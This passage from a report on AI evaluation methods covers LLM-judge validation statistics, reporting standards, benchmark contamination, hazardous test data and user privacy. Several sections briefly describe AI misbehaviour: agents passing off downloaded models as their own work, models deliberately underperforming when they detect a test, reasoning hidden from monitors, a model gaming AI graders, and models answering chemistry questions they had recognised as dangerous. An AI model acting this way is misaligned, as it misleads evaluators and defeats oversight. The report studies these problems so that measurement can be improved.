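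estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on everything − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. In the example, the best value is about 0.15. The table compares the typical error of each method with 500 human labels:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1978 formula, with error rates from the random sample | 1.2 |
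| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 1.0 |
| Counting failures in the random sample and ignoring the judge | 0.44 |
| PPI++, λ = 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Stratified sample, half flagged and half unflagged | 0.24 |

Three of the methods that use the judge's scores do worse than ignoring the judge, or barely better. When failures are this rare, the judge is most useful for deciding which conversations people should read. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes on chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Lee and colleagues also show that a judge helps most when the true rate is near 50%.

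Developers will want to reuse old labels, but each method can then fail for a different reason. Suppose people marked 10% of the conversations in last year's labelled set as failures and the judge marked 13.5%. The original form of prediction-powered inference would subtract that 3.5-point difference from the judge's 5.85% this year and report 2.35%. The 1978 formula would still give 1%, provided the judge's error rates hadn't changed.

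Fiedler shows that a judge's error rates can change when it grades a different model. He summarises a judge's quality as its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Applying one set of error rates to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A developer who saves money by validating the judge on only one model may therefore release the worse model.

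### Which questions the test happened to include

Even with a perfect grader, the choice of test items adds uncertainty to the results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark might have included.

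Suppose the developer had made its 100,000 conversations by running 100 scenarios 1,000 times each, and the model always failed in half the scenarios and never in the others. The standard error of the failure rate for scenarios of this kind would be 5 percentage points, because the developer sampled only 100 of them, and running the same ones more times would not reduce it. Treating the conversations as independent would wrongly give 0.16 points.

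Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which handle this by giving each question its own difficulty. In a simple version, if p is the probability that a model answers correctly:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = model's ability − question's difficulty

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. The analysis estimates abilities and difficulties together and treats the questions as a random draw from a larger population. With 22 language models and three benchmarks, the method gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages but with narrower margins of error. Those narrower margins are trustworthy only if the method's additional assumptions hold.

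The method can also help a developer decide whether to add questions or repeat existing ones. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two reasoning tasks on which models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, each model was fairly consistent on any one question, but results varied a lot between questions, so adding questions would help. On logic problems the pattern was reversed, so more repetitions would help.

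None of this corrects for an inaccurate judge. The benchmarks in the study had answer keys, but if a judge does the grading and wrongly fails every answer in Swahili, the mixed model will overestimate how difficult the Swahili questions are.

### Scanning transcripts for cheating and test awareness

A correct verdict on the final answer can also mislead if the model cheated to reach that answer, so evaluators have judges scan the full transcript. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* describes a benchmark for AI agents that train other models, in which an agent could download a finished model and pass it off as its own. A judge looks for such cheating, and a flagged run gets only the score of the untrained model.

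False alarms matter more here, because they erase honest results. If agents cheat in 1% of runs and the scanner has the same error rates as the judge above, about 85% of the runs it penalises will involve no cheating. A person should probably read each flagged transcript before the score changes. Staff can measure how much cheating the scanner misses by planting transcripts of known cheating.

Scanners also look for signs of test awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such a scan can't find reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and told readers to consider the results together with its findings on test awareness and the limits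 of its monitoring.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues warn in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that models may deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. A developer could compare failure rates in transcripts with and without signs of test awareness, although the scenarios in the two groups may also differ in how difficult or suspicious they were.

### Unreliable human labels

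All these methods treat human labels as correct, but people make mistakes too. When failures are rare, even a low rate of human error can badly distort the results. Suppose that people catch every real failure but wrongly mark 1% of acceptable answers as failures. Across the 100,000 conversations, they would label 1,990 as failures, of which only 1,000 were real. The judge would flag 900 of the real failures and about 50 of the other 990, so its measured catch rate would be 950 / 1,990, or 48%, although its true catch rate is 90%.

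This kind of random error makes the judge look worse than it is. Shared errors are more dangerous. If people and the judge both overlook bad advice that sounds confident, they will agree, and the measured catch rate will be too high.

The objection is therefore a good reason to improve the labels, but not to do without them. If a stronger model replaces people, as when *Beyond the Surface* used three other models as its reference, that model needs to be validated too. A second person could reread every conversation that anyone marked as a failure, about ten of the 500 in the example. They should also reread some that everyone passed, since checking only the disagreements would miss errors that everyone made. Staff should look up facts that can settle the matter, such as the correct dose of a drug.

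*TASTE* found that discussion had mixed results on matters of judgement. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their preferences matched those of colleagues outside the discussion 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, agreement was 49% overall but 68% among judgements made with strong confidence. Those were only 65 of 353 comparisons, so the higher figure leaves out most of the hard cases. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. More time might have helped, though nobody has tested this.

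### What a validation record must hold

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and to check the grader for bias. The errors above suggest what an outsider would need in order to repeat that check:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Sample | Source and dates of the conversations, number labelled, and each group's chance of selection |
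| Human agreement | Number of readers per item, whether they saw the judge's verdict, kappa between them, how they settled disputes, and the share of unclear cases |
| Error rates | Catch rate and false-alarm rate for each type of failure, language and tested model, with counts and margins of error |
| Judge version | Exact model, prompt, rubric, order of options, settings, and treatment of invalid replies |
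| Triggers | Changes after which the developer must collect new labels |

Weighting a stratified sample correctly requires knowing each item's chance of selection. Error rates need to be broken down by language because an overall rate can hide poor performance in one language. A judge that catches 95% of failures in English and 45% in Swahili catches 90% overall if a tenth of the failures are in Swahili and the rest are in English. The number of failures in each language matters too, since a catch rate of 100% may be based on only two failures.

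The record should include a judge model's settings because they can change its verdicts. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, the least random setting, but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

Any change to the judge, prompt or rubric should trigger revalidation, as should a new language, type of user or model under test. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at going after what an AI grader will rate highly (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). If so, a judge that worked well on older models could score this one too highly. Developers can also rerun the judge regularly on a fixed set of labelled conversations to detect whether a vendor has changed it without telling them. But the fixed set contains only old answers, so each new model still needs some fresh labels.

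## Reporting standards for automated evaluations

A validation record covers only the grader. To interpret a score, an outsider also needs to know why somebody ran the test, what went into it and how they ran the model. Between August 2025 and July 2026, researchers and governments proposed at least seven standards for recording this information. The standards overlap a good deal, but most published results still include very little of the information they cover.

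### What goes into a record

An evaluator starts with the objective (the decision or claim the test should inform) and the construct (the ability or behaviour it measures). In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define the construct in advance and state what they are leaving out. The Network also warns that automation can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. A developer who wants to measure dangerous advice might end up counting replies that omit the words "see a doctor".

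The record should give the source and number of test items and explain how the evaluator split them. The split matters because evaluators often try several prompts or rubrics before the final run. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly with each of 20 prompts. On 100 questions, the best-scoring prompt will typically get about 78% or 79% by luck, then fall back to 70% on new questions. The Network says that using the same items for adjustment and final results is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, then using 70–80% of the rest for adjustment and 20–30% for the reported result, although a very large test needs a smaller share for adjustment.

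Evaluation settings include the temperature (how random the model's output is), the maximum length of an answer, the amount of reasoning, the safeguards in force and the company that hosts the model. A low maximum length can cut a model off before it reaches its answer, and some hosts run a compressed version of the model, which performs worse. The testing software also affects scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The scores were 63.7 and 48.8, and they differed because the evaluators had used different software.

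The grader entry lists the program or judge model, its rubric and its human validation. The evaluation also needs a version number so that readers can tell when two scores come from different tests. Opus 4.5's scores of 42% and 95% on CORE-Bench, for example, came from different versions of the grader. Each log needs a label that marks it as the final run or a trial run. The last two entries are the uncertainty in the result and the limits on what readers can conclude from it.

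For the developer with 100,000 conversations, a short record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Help decide whether to release the chatbot to the public |
| Construct | Share of replies with medical advice that would probably injure someone who followed it; excludes correct advice to people who plan to misuse it |
| Items | 100,000 real conversations, chosen at random from users who allow this; the chatbot writes one new reply to each |
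| Splits | 5 other conversations for exploration and 2,000 for adjusting the rubric |
| Settings | Chatbot build of 2 November; standard instructions; temperature 1; at most 2,000 words; medium reasoning; no tools; safeguards on; company's own servers |
| Grader | Judge model (exact version), rubric 1.2, temperature 0; two people read each of 500 replies without seeing its verdict |
| Version | Evaluation 2.0.1, with the identifier of the exact code |
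| Logs | Complete for the chatbot and the judge; labelled as the final run |
| Uncertainty | Judge flagged 5.85%. People confirmed 38 of 250 flagged replies and found no failures in 250 unflagged ones. Estimated rate 0.9%, but missed failures could raise it to about 2% |
| Limits | English only; one reply per conversation; no evidence on whether users follow the advice |

The uncertainty entry is probably the most useful one for the release committee, because either the judge's 5.85% or the corrected 0.9% alone would mislead the committee.

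### From STREAM to the International Network

STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues released in August 2025, covers developers' reports on tests of chemical and biological dangers. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under STREAM, developers explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, and how they tried to bring out the model's full ability. They also report the model's performance, compare it with a human or other baseline, and explain how they reached their conclusion. If a model graded the answers, they should identify it and say how they checked its grades. STREAM does not cover the chatbot test above.

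In November 2025, Ruchira Dhar and colleagues proposed EvalCards (Evaluation Disclosure Cards), which summarize how a developer evaluated a model and are meant for practitioners as well as researchers. In December, Florian Bordes and colleagues proposed Eval Factsheets, a questionnaire about the test itself. Its five parts cover who made the test and when, what it evaluates, what it consists of, how it works, and in what ways it is reliable and valid. Some answers are mandatory and others recommended. A factsheet could describe the developer's judge and rubric well, but somebody would still have to record what happened when a particular model was tested.

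CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, published a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. It is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI at developers, third-party evaluators and companies that use AI systems. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that its recommendations cover the tested model's internet access, the uncertainty in results and the need to qualify claims.

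NIST does not appear to have finalised AI 800-2. The Network still linked to the draft in July 2026, and NIST's list of AI news showed no final version in early December, though the list may be incomplete. NIST has started a new series, SP 2400, but SP 2400-801, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is a separate draft about uplift studies.

Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026 and described in a paper that June, is a file format and shared database for evaluation results. Each record has blocks for the source of the result, the model, the settings and the scores. An optional companion file holds individual questions and answers. Batzner and colleagues kept the required fields to a minimum so that the database could include old results with missing details. One field shows whether the developer or an independent party ran the test. Another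 shows whether higher scores are better, since 0.31 might be good on a test of toxic language but poor on a coding test. Nobody can alter an accepted record, so contributors must publish corrections openly. By May the database held more than 200,000 results.

The similarly named Evaluation Cards, also from June 2026, combine these records with descriptions of benchmarks and models. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) based the framework on 52 papers, from which two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations, and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. It covers an evaluation's design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. The online version has 28 fields, all optional. It also breaks a score down into its parts. For example, it shows that GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" refers to the advanced questions in a 500-question version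 run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

The most recent of the seven is the Network's guide, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as the group's first best-practice document. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators who use existing tests, and it does not cover how to build a test or interpret its results. It has no form to fill in, but evaluators who follow it report more about their decisions than Every Eval Ever requires. They should record every change to a prompt or rubric, the reason for it and its effect, along with the settings they tried and rejected, which would let an outsider see how many rubrics they had tried.

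### Preregistration

An evaluator can also preregister the evaluation, which means writing down the plan before seeing any results. In the Network's version, the evaluator documents, reviews and approves the experiments and a draft of the report before setting up the model.

Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor in 19 categories of misbehaviour, the number that Sheahan and Carroll used. Even if nothing has changed, each category might have a 5% chance of showing an apparent improvement. If the categories are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one will show an improvement, which the developer could present as the main finding. A preregistered plan would specify the main category, the rubric, the number of conversations and the failure rate at which the developer would delay the release.

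Evaluators will still sometimes have to depart from their plans, for instance to repair a grader that rejects correct answers. They can then report the change and give the score with and without it.

Preregistration is more convincing from a third-party evaluator that doesn't yet have the model than from the developer, which can run the whole test privately and then register a plan that suits the result. Developers can also register several plans and publish only the one that worked, unless the registry shows all of them. The need to keep test items secret is a smaller obstacle, because an evaluator can instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the plan that would no longer match if anyone changed the text.

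It is hard to tell how common preregistration is. None of the benchmarks in Evaluation Cards had a link to a preregistered plan, but its source databases don't appear to collect such links, so the links would be missing even if some evaluators had preregistered.

### The EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to some of these practices. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a company one way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which are roughly the most powerful ones.

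Before a signatory puts such a model on the EU market, it must normally send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model and explains how the company identified, assessed and reduced the risks and why it considers them acceptable. It also includes reports from any independent evaluators. For each relevant evaluation, the company must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If 1% of answers are harmful, five samples have only about a 5% chance of including one. The Code allows the AI Office to ask for more samples, and the office would need about 300 for a 95% chance.

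Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the standard for the evaluations themselves. As the Network notes, they must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result does not come from faults in the test, such as contamination or a poor judge. External validity means the result also holds outside the test, which may not be true if the model behaves better when it detects an evaluation. Reproducibility means another team can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

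The Code does not prescribe a form with fixed fields, so two companies could document the same test quite differently. Companies need to publish only a summary of the model report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office may therefore have much better records than the public.

### How much evaluators publish

The best evidence on public records comes from Reuel and colleagues, who applied Evaluation Cards to about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

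| Check | Number examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Settings needed to rerun a test | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 96.5% lacked at least one |
| Documentation of the benchmark | 635 benchmarks | Median 10.7% complete |
| Who reported the result | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark | 98.2% had results from only one party |
| Agreement between organisations | 181 groups of results on the same metric | 51.9% differed by more than 5% |

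For most tests, the check on settings required only the temperature, which was missing from 93.9% of results, and the maximum output length, which was missing from 95.6%. Tests of agents also needed a plan and limits on the run, and none had them. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and third parties had reported, third parties filled in 16.6% of the settings on average, while developers filled in 0.0%.

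These figures describe the database, which may lack details that the original evaluator published. If a developer gave the temperature in an appendix and a contributor copied only the score, the check would count the temperature as missing. Some commercial models don't let users choose a temperature. Somebody could estimate the size of this problem by searching the original reports of 200 randomly chosen results for the missing settings. The 3.5% that passed may still not be reproducible, because the check ignores the hardware and the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

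The median of 10.7% is equivalent to three complete fields out of 28. Reuel and colleagues took most descriptions of benchmarks from a separate project, in which a language model compiles them from papers and websites. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a description, so the median benchmark had none, even if its creators had documented it thoroughly elsewhere. The low median is a fair measure of what users of the database can see, but it is weak evidence of how carefully people document benchmarks. Completeness also doesn't measure accuracy, since a field counts as complete even if the information in it is false.

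Having only one party report results is a more serious problem for some models than others. The 98.2% figure gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as a leading chatbot, so the share would probably be lower if popular models counted for more. Results that only the developer had reported were more common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The safety figure may be too low, because many of the safety tests in developers' system cards are private and may never enter a public database. Results from a second party also add little if that party uses the same faulty grader.

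The last row of the table shows that organisations often disagree, but not why. Reuel and colleagues used the same 5% threshold for every benchmark, regardless of its size. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs will differ by more than five percentage points about a third of the time. With 10,000 questions, a gap of three points would almost certainly be real, but it would fall below the threshold. The database also has to merge different names for the same model, and a wrong match could make two different models look like one model with inconsistent scores.

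Despite these weaknesses, the share of results missing basic settings is too large to dismiss. Even if contributors had lost the settings for half of the incomplete results, nearly half of all results would still have come without a setting that takes seconds to record.

### Objections to the NIST draft

NIST took comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 but did not plan to publish them, so the publicly known comments are mainly those that commenters released themselves.

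Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a gap between benchmark scores and how agents perform in use. It draws on the researchers' own study of 14 models, which included more than 500 runs and twelve measures of reliability. The measures include whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task and whether small changes in wording worsen its performance.

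Suppose two agents each average 80% on 100 booking tasks. Agent A always succeeds on the same 80 and always fails on the rest, while agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task. If both attempt each task five times, A succeeds every time on 80 tasks, but B does so on only about 33. A company could use A for the 80 tasks it handles well and give the others to staff, but it would have to check all of B's work. The average score doesn't show this difference, so an evaluator should record repeated runs and the result on each item. Every Eval Ever can store both, but the file with individual results is optional.

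A good average can hide poor results for a small group, as with the judge that missed failures in Swahili. This is a problem for anyone concerned with discrimination, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance, which also sent NIST a comment letter. The sample record above would not show such a difference unless the evaluator added results for each group. Doing so requires data on who the applicants are, which many benchmarks don't contain.

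NIST wrote the draft for technical staff, but The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluation results. The comment recommends that NIST address certification and acknowledge readers without technical training. This seems right, because an insurer may not realise that a missing temperature setting makes a score difficult to check. As one remedy, Evaluation Cards by default replace the list of missing settings with a plain statement that nobody has documented how the evaluator prompted the model.

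### The cost to small evaluators

A large developer can assign staff to documentation, but a small third-party evaluator may have only a few people. If it runs 40 benchmarks on ten models, it has 400 results. Filling in 28 fields by hand for each result, at one minute per field, would take about 187 hours, or roughly five weeks of one person's work. Much of that time would be spent copying the same information.

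Software can do most of the copying. Batzner and colleagues provide converters that turn existing logs from three widely used testing programs into standard records, and a checker that looks for missing fields and wrong formats. An evaluator who uses one of these programs can record the model's name, the settings and the scores with almost no extra work. Someone who wrote their own testing code would first have to write a converter. This favours evaluators who use the common programs, though those programs also make mistakes less likely.

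Automatic extraction is less reliable when the information is in prose. A language model writes the benchmark descriptions in Evaluation Cards, and the project checks the facts automatically. If 3% of entries were still wrong, a description with 20 entries would have a 46% chance of containing at least one error. People should therefore check a sample, as they would with any other judge.

The Network left open which items an evaluator with limited resources should prioritize. A sensible rule would be to start with what nobody can reconstruct later: the objective, the construct, the reasons for any changes, the human labels, and complete logs that the software saves automatically. The evaluator in the example could write the objective and construct once per benchmark instead of once per result. At an hour per benchmark, 40 benchmarks would take about a working week.

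Small evaluators, however, do not explain most of the gap in public records. Developers supplied fewer settings than third parties for the same models and benchmarks, although a company that can train a leading model has the resources to report its temperature setting. None of the seven standards requires developers to report these settings. Batzner and colleagues accept partial records, and Reuel and colleagues display omissions without giving a grade. This makes it easy to contribute, but a developer loses little by leaving a field blank. Buyers could change that by refusing to consider scores reported without their settings, and they could use an automatic check instead of reading each record themselves.

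## Control of test data, logs and user records

A developer can publish a temperature setting without harming anybody. The rest of an evaluation log is harder to share, because it may contain the answers to a test that is still in use, instructions for making a poison, or a user's account of an illness. Outsiders who want to check a score need some of this material, so somebody has to decide how much they get. Sensible rules depend on the kind of data:

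| Data | Who holds it | Who sees it | Reuse | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | The test's author or a trusted third party | Evaluators, but not the model's developer | Later tests, never training | Seldom; publish once the test is retired |
| Hazardous content | A few vetted organisations | Vetted experts | Safety tests only | When nobody needs it to check a result |
| User conversations | The company that collected them | A few trained staff | Purposes that users know about | On request, and after a fixed period |
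| Sensitive traits | Whoever runs the bias test | The people running it | Finding and correcting bias | Once the bias is corrected |

### How test answers leak

Contamination often begins when researchers publish a benchmark's questions so that others can use them. People discuss the answers on forums, and AI developers copy these pages when they collect training data from the web. SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed because its tasks come from public software projects, where anyone can read the original fixes.

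In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, while a judge model rated how much they revealed. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. OpenAI published examples but not a rate, so the size of the score inflation is still unknown. A model that reproduces an answer was almost certainly trained on it, but failure to reproduce it doesn't rule that out.

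A developer can also search its own training data, but standard filters look for long runs of identical text and so miss reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded duplicates in the published training data of Olmo 3. For each test item, they found the training examples closest in meaning, then had an LLM judge whether learning to solve the example would be enough to solve the item. They found duplicates of at least 76% of the programming contest problems in CodeForces and of every short Python task in MBPP. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

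The MBPP figure is less worrying than it sounds, because any large collection of code will contain answers to exercises such as writing a function that flattens a nested list. The training experiments are more worrying. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. It did not improve on a related test, but that comparison is weak because the model had scored near chance there to begin with. When duplicates made up about 4 in every 10,000 training items, the natural rate they estimated, accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. They made these duplicates themselves and found none of MuSR in the data they searched, so the result doesn't mean that published MuSR scores are 10 points too high.

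Agents that can use the web may find the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran research agents on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, one of the older benchmarks, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got about 98% of those right, compared with 84% when its search led to benchmark-related websites but not to the question or answer. If the questions were equally difficult, the leaks added roughly 0.25 × 14 = 3.5 percentage points to its score. But questions that many websites copy may be easier, and then the leaks added less. Across the six benchmarks, Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation at 4%.

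An evaluator who has kept a list of the pages an agent visited can correct a score inflated by leaked answers. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, after an improved detector flagged 11 unintended solutions in a run with several agents. The company blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

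### Canary strings, private splits and sequestered data

A canary string is a unique code that benchmark creators put in their files so that AI developers can exclude the files from training. It works only if developers filter for it. *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce a canary string. Google has chosen to filter for the text of benchmark questions instead of the strings, which also catches copies that have lost the string. Searching for both would take little extra work and catch more. The ability to reproduce the string doesn't prove that a model was trained on the questions, since people also paste the string into blog posts about evaluation.

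With a private split, a benchmark's authors publish some of the questions and keep the rest private. If a model scores 85% on 200 public questions and 70% on 200 equally difficult private ones, the gap is very unlikely to be luck, and the authors should suspect contamination. Equal scores do not rule out contamination, because in the MuSR experiment the model's score improved as much on the unseen half of the questions as on the half it had trained on.

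Sequestered data offers stronger protection because developers see none of the questions. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a closed testbed where data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's name, score and margin of uncertainty, with the dataset, task and metric. For example, a hospital could learn how well leading models read its scans without giving the scans to any AI company, and the companies would get comparable scores.

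The programme began with three tests and results from one model. NIST wants to expand it to hundreds of tests and eventually to handle sensitive but unclassified government data. For now, NIST chooses datasets by how easy they are to add and their expected impact, and it tests models in the order they arrive.

A testbed is fully closed only if its operator runs the model on its own computers. Some companies offer their best models only over the internet, so the questions would have to pass through their servers. NIST's road map does not explain how NIST would handle this. A contract could forbid the company to keep the questions, but NIST would have to rely on the company to comply. Scores can also reveal information about the questions. A developer that submits many versions of a model and sees every score can keep the version that best fits the hidden questions without having read them.

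### The FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena disputes

Epoch AI, a research group, released the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. The next month OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%, compared with below 2% for earlier models. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. The holdout set was to have 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see, but Epoch had not finished it when the dispute broke out in January 2025.

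In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch also admitted that it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians who wrote them. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o3, and there is no public evidence that it did. Still, an agreement about training does not rule out other uses, such as choosing between versions of a model by their FrontierMath scores.

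The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was different from the December model, the two tests used different sets of problems, and OpenAI may have used more compute. But with a finished holdout set, Epoch could have checked the 25% score when OpenAI reported it.

Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Companies whose models take part can receive some of these questions and votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received a combined 29.7%. They also found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

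To test how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained one model without it and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. The first won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena questions, and the second won 49.9%. LMArena, which runs the website, objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain among human voters. That is a fair criticism of the figure, but a company that knows what visitors usually ask surely has some advantage.

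LMArena also pointed out that any developer could test models before release, though a large company can afford to test more of them. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will typically score about 20 points too high. New votes gradually correct this if the company releases the version it tested. Meta did not do so with the Llama 4 version that reached second place in April 2025, which was an experimental one that the public could not download.

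In both cases, readers of the scores needed to know who owned the data and who had seen it. The number of private versions is just as easy to publish, and publishing these facts would not reveal any test questions.

### Hazardous content

Evaluators who test whether a model could help somebody make a weapon have a further reason to keep their questions secret, which is that the questions themselves could reveal dangerous information. They can instead ask about less dangerous knowledge that tends to go with it. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues released WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions of this kind on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, after removing the most sensitive material. Anyone can rerun WMDP, but any developer can also train on it. A high score is also only indirect evidence that a model is dangerous.

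*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a private set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate research or harm. Chemists wrote the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level expertise reviewed them. CAISSI and other US government experts advised Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, on the scope and the types of question. Scale AI released the results in October 2026. More than 30 models answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored around 32% without a model's help and 48% with it. The models often recognised that a question could be dangerous and usually answered anyway.

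In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell of Scale says governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. But keeping the test private means an outside chemist who doubts an answer in the key can't check it, and Scale both built the test and reported the results. A government chemist with access could re-mark a random 60 of the 600 questions and publish only the error rate.

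A model's log needs at least as much protection as the test questions, because it may be more useful to a criminal. If a model answers 67% of DualChem correctly, its log contains about 400 correct answers to questions that chemists chose for their potential for harm. The judge's log needs the same protection because it repeats the answers.

In cybersecurity, the test itself may produce the most hazardous material. If a model discovers an unknown flaw in real software, the log will contain instructions for exploiting it. Evaluators normally tell the software's maintainers and withhold the details until a fix is available, often for up to 90 days. They can publish the log afterwards, unlike a recipe for a nerve agent, which will never be safe to publish.

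An evaluator can publish its results while keeping its test items private. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this, publishing a report on each model and the methods behind its 17 benchmarks. In November 2026, it estimated that a single attempt to break a model's safeguards against chemical misuse had a 1.4% chance of success for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Buyers can use these figures to compare models, but they have to trust Gray Swan that the attacks were realistic.

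### Real user conversations

Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. Under EU law, consent requires a clear and informed choice, so a setting that is on by default does not count. Companies often rely instead on "legitimate interests", which OpenAI cites in its European privacy policy as a basis for improving its services. To rely on this basis, a company must have a genuine interest in the work, need the personal data for it, and check that users' interests don't outweigh its own.

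Evaluators can make a good case that they need real conversations, since models often recognise invented ones as tests. Using conversations about health is harder to justify, because the GDPR bans the use of health data unless one of several exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not among them. A developer would probably need explicit consent before testing a model on a conversation about somebody's depression. It could filter out all such conversations, but then it couldn't measure how often the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Users also write about relatives and colleagues, who never saw the setting and can't change it.

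De-identification reduces the risk to privacy but does not eliminate it. Suppose the 100,000 test conversations contain 50,000 names, addresses and phone numbers. Software that removes 99% of them leaves 500. Even if it removed them all, the remaining text could still identify someone by mentioning a rare disease, a small town and an unusual job. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million web searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters identified one woman within days from her searches. Language models make this kind of identification easier. Robin Staab and colleagues reported in 2023 that models could infer traits such as location and income from Reddit comments with up to 85% accuracy, and that standard anonymising software did not reliably prevent it.

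De-identification protects users fairly well from an employee who skims the data, but much less from somebody looking for a particular person. If the developer can still link a conversation to an account, the GDPR continues to apply, including the user's right to ask for deletion in many circumstances.

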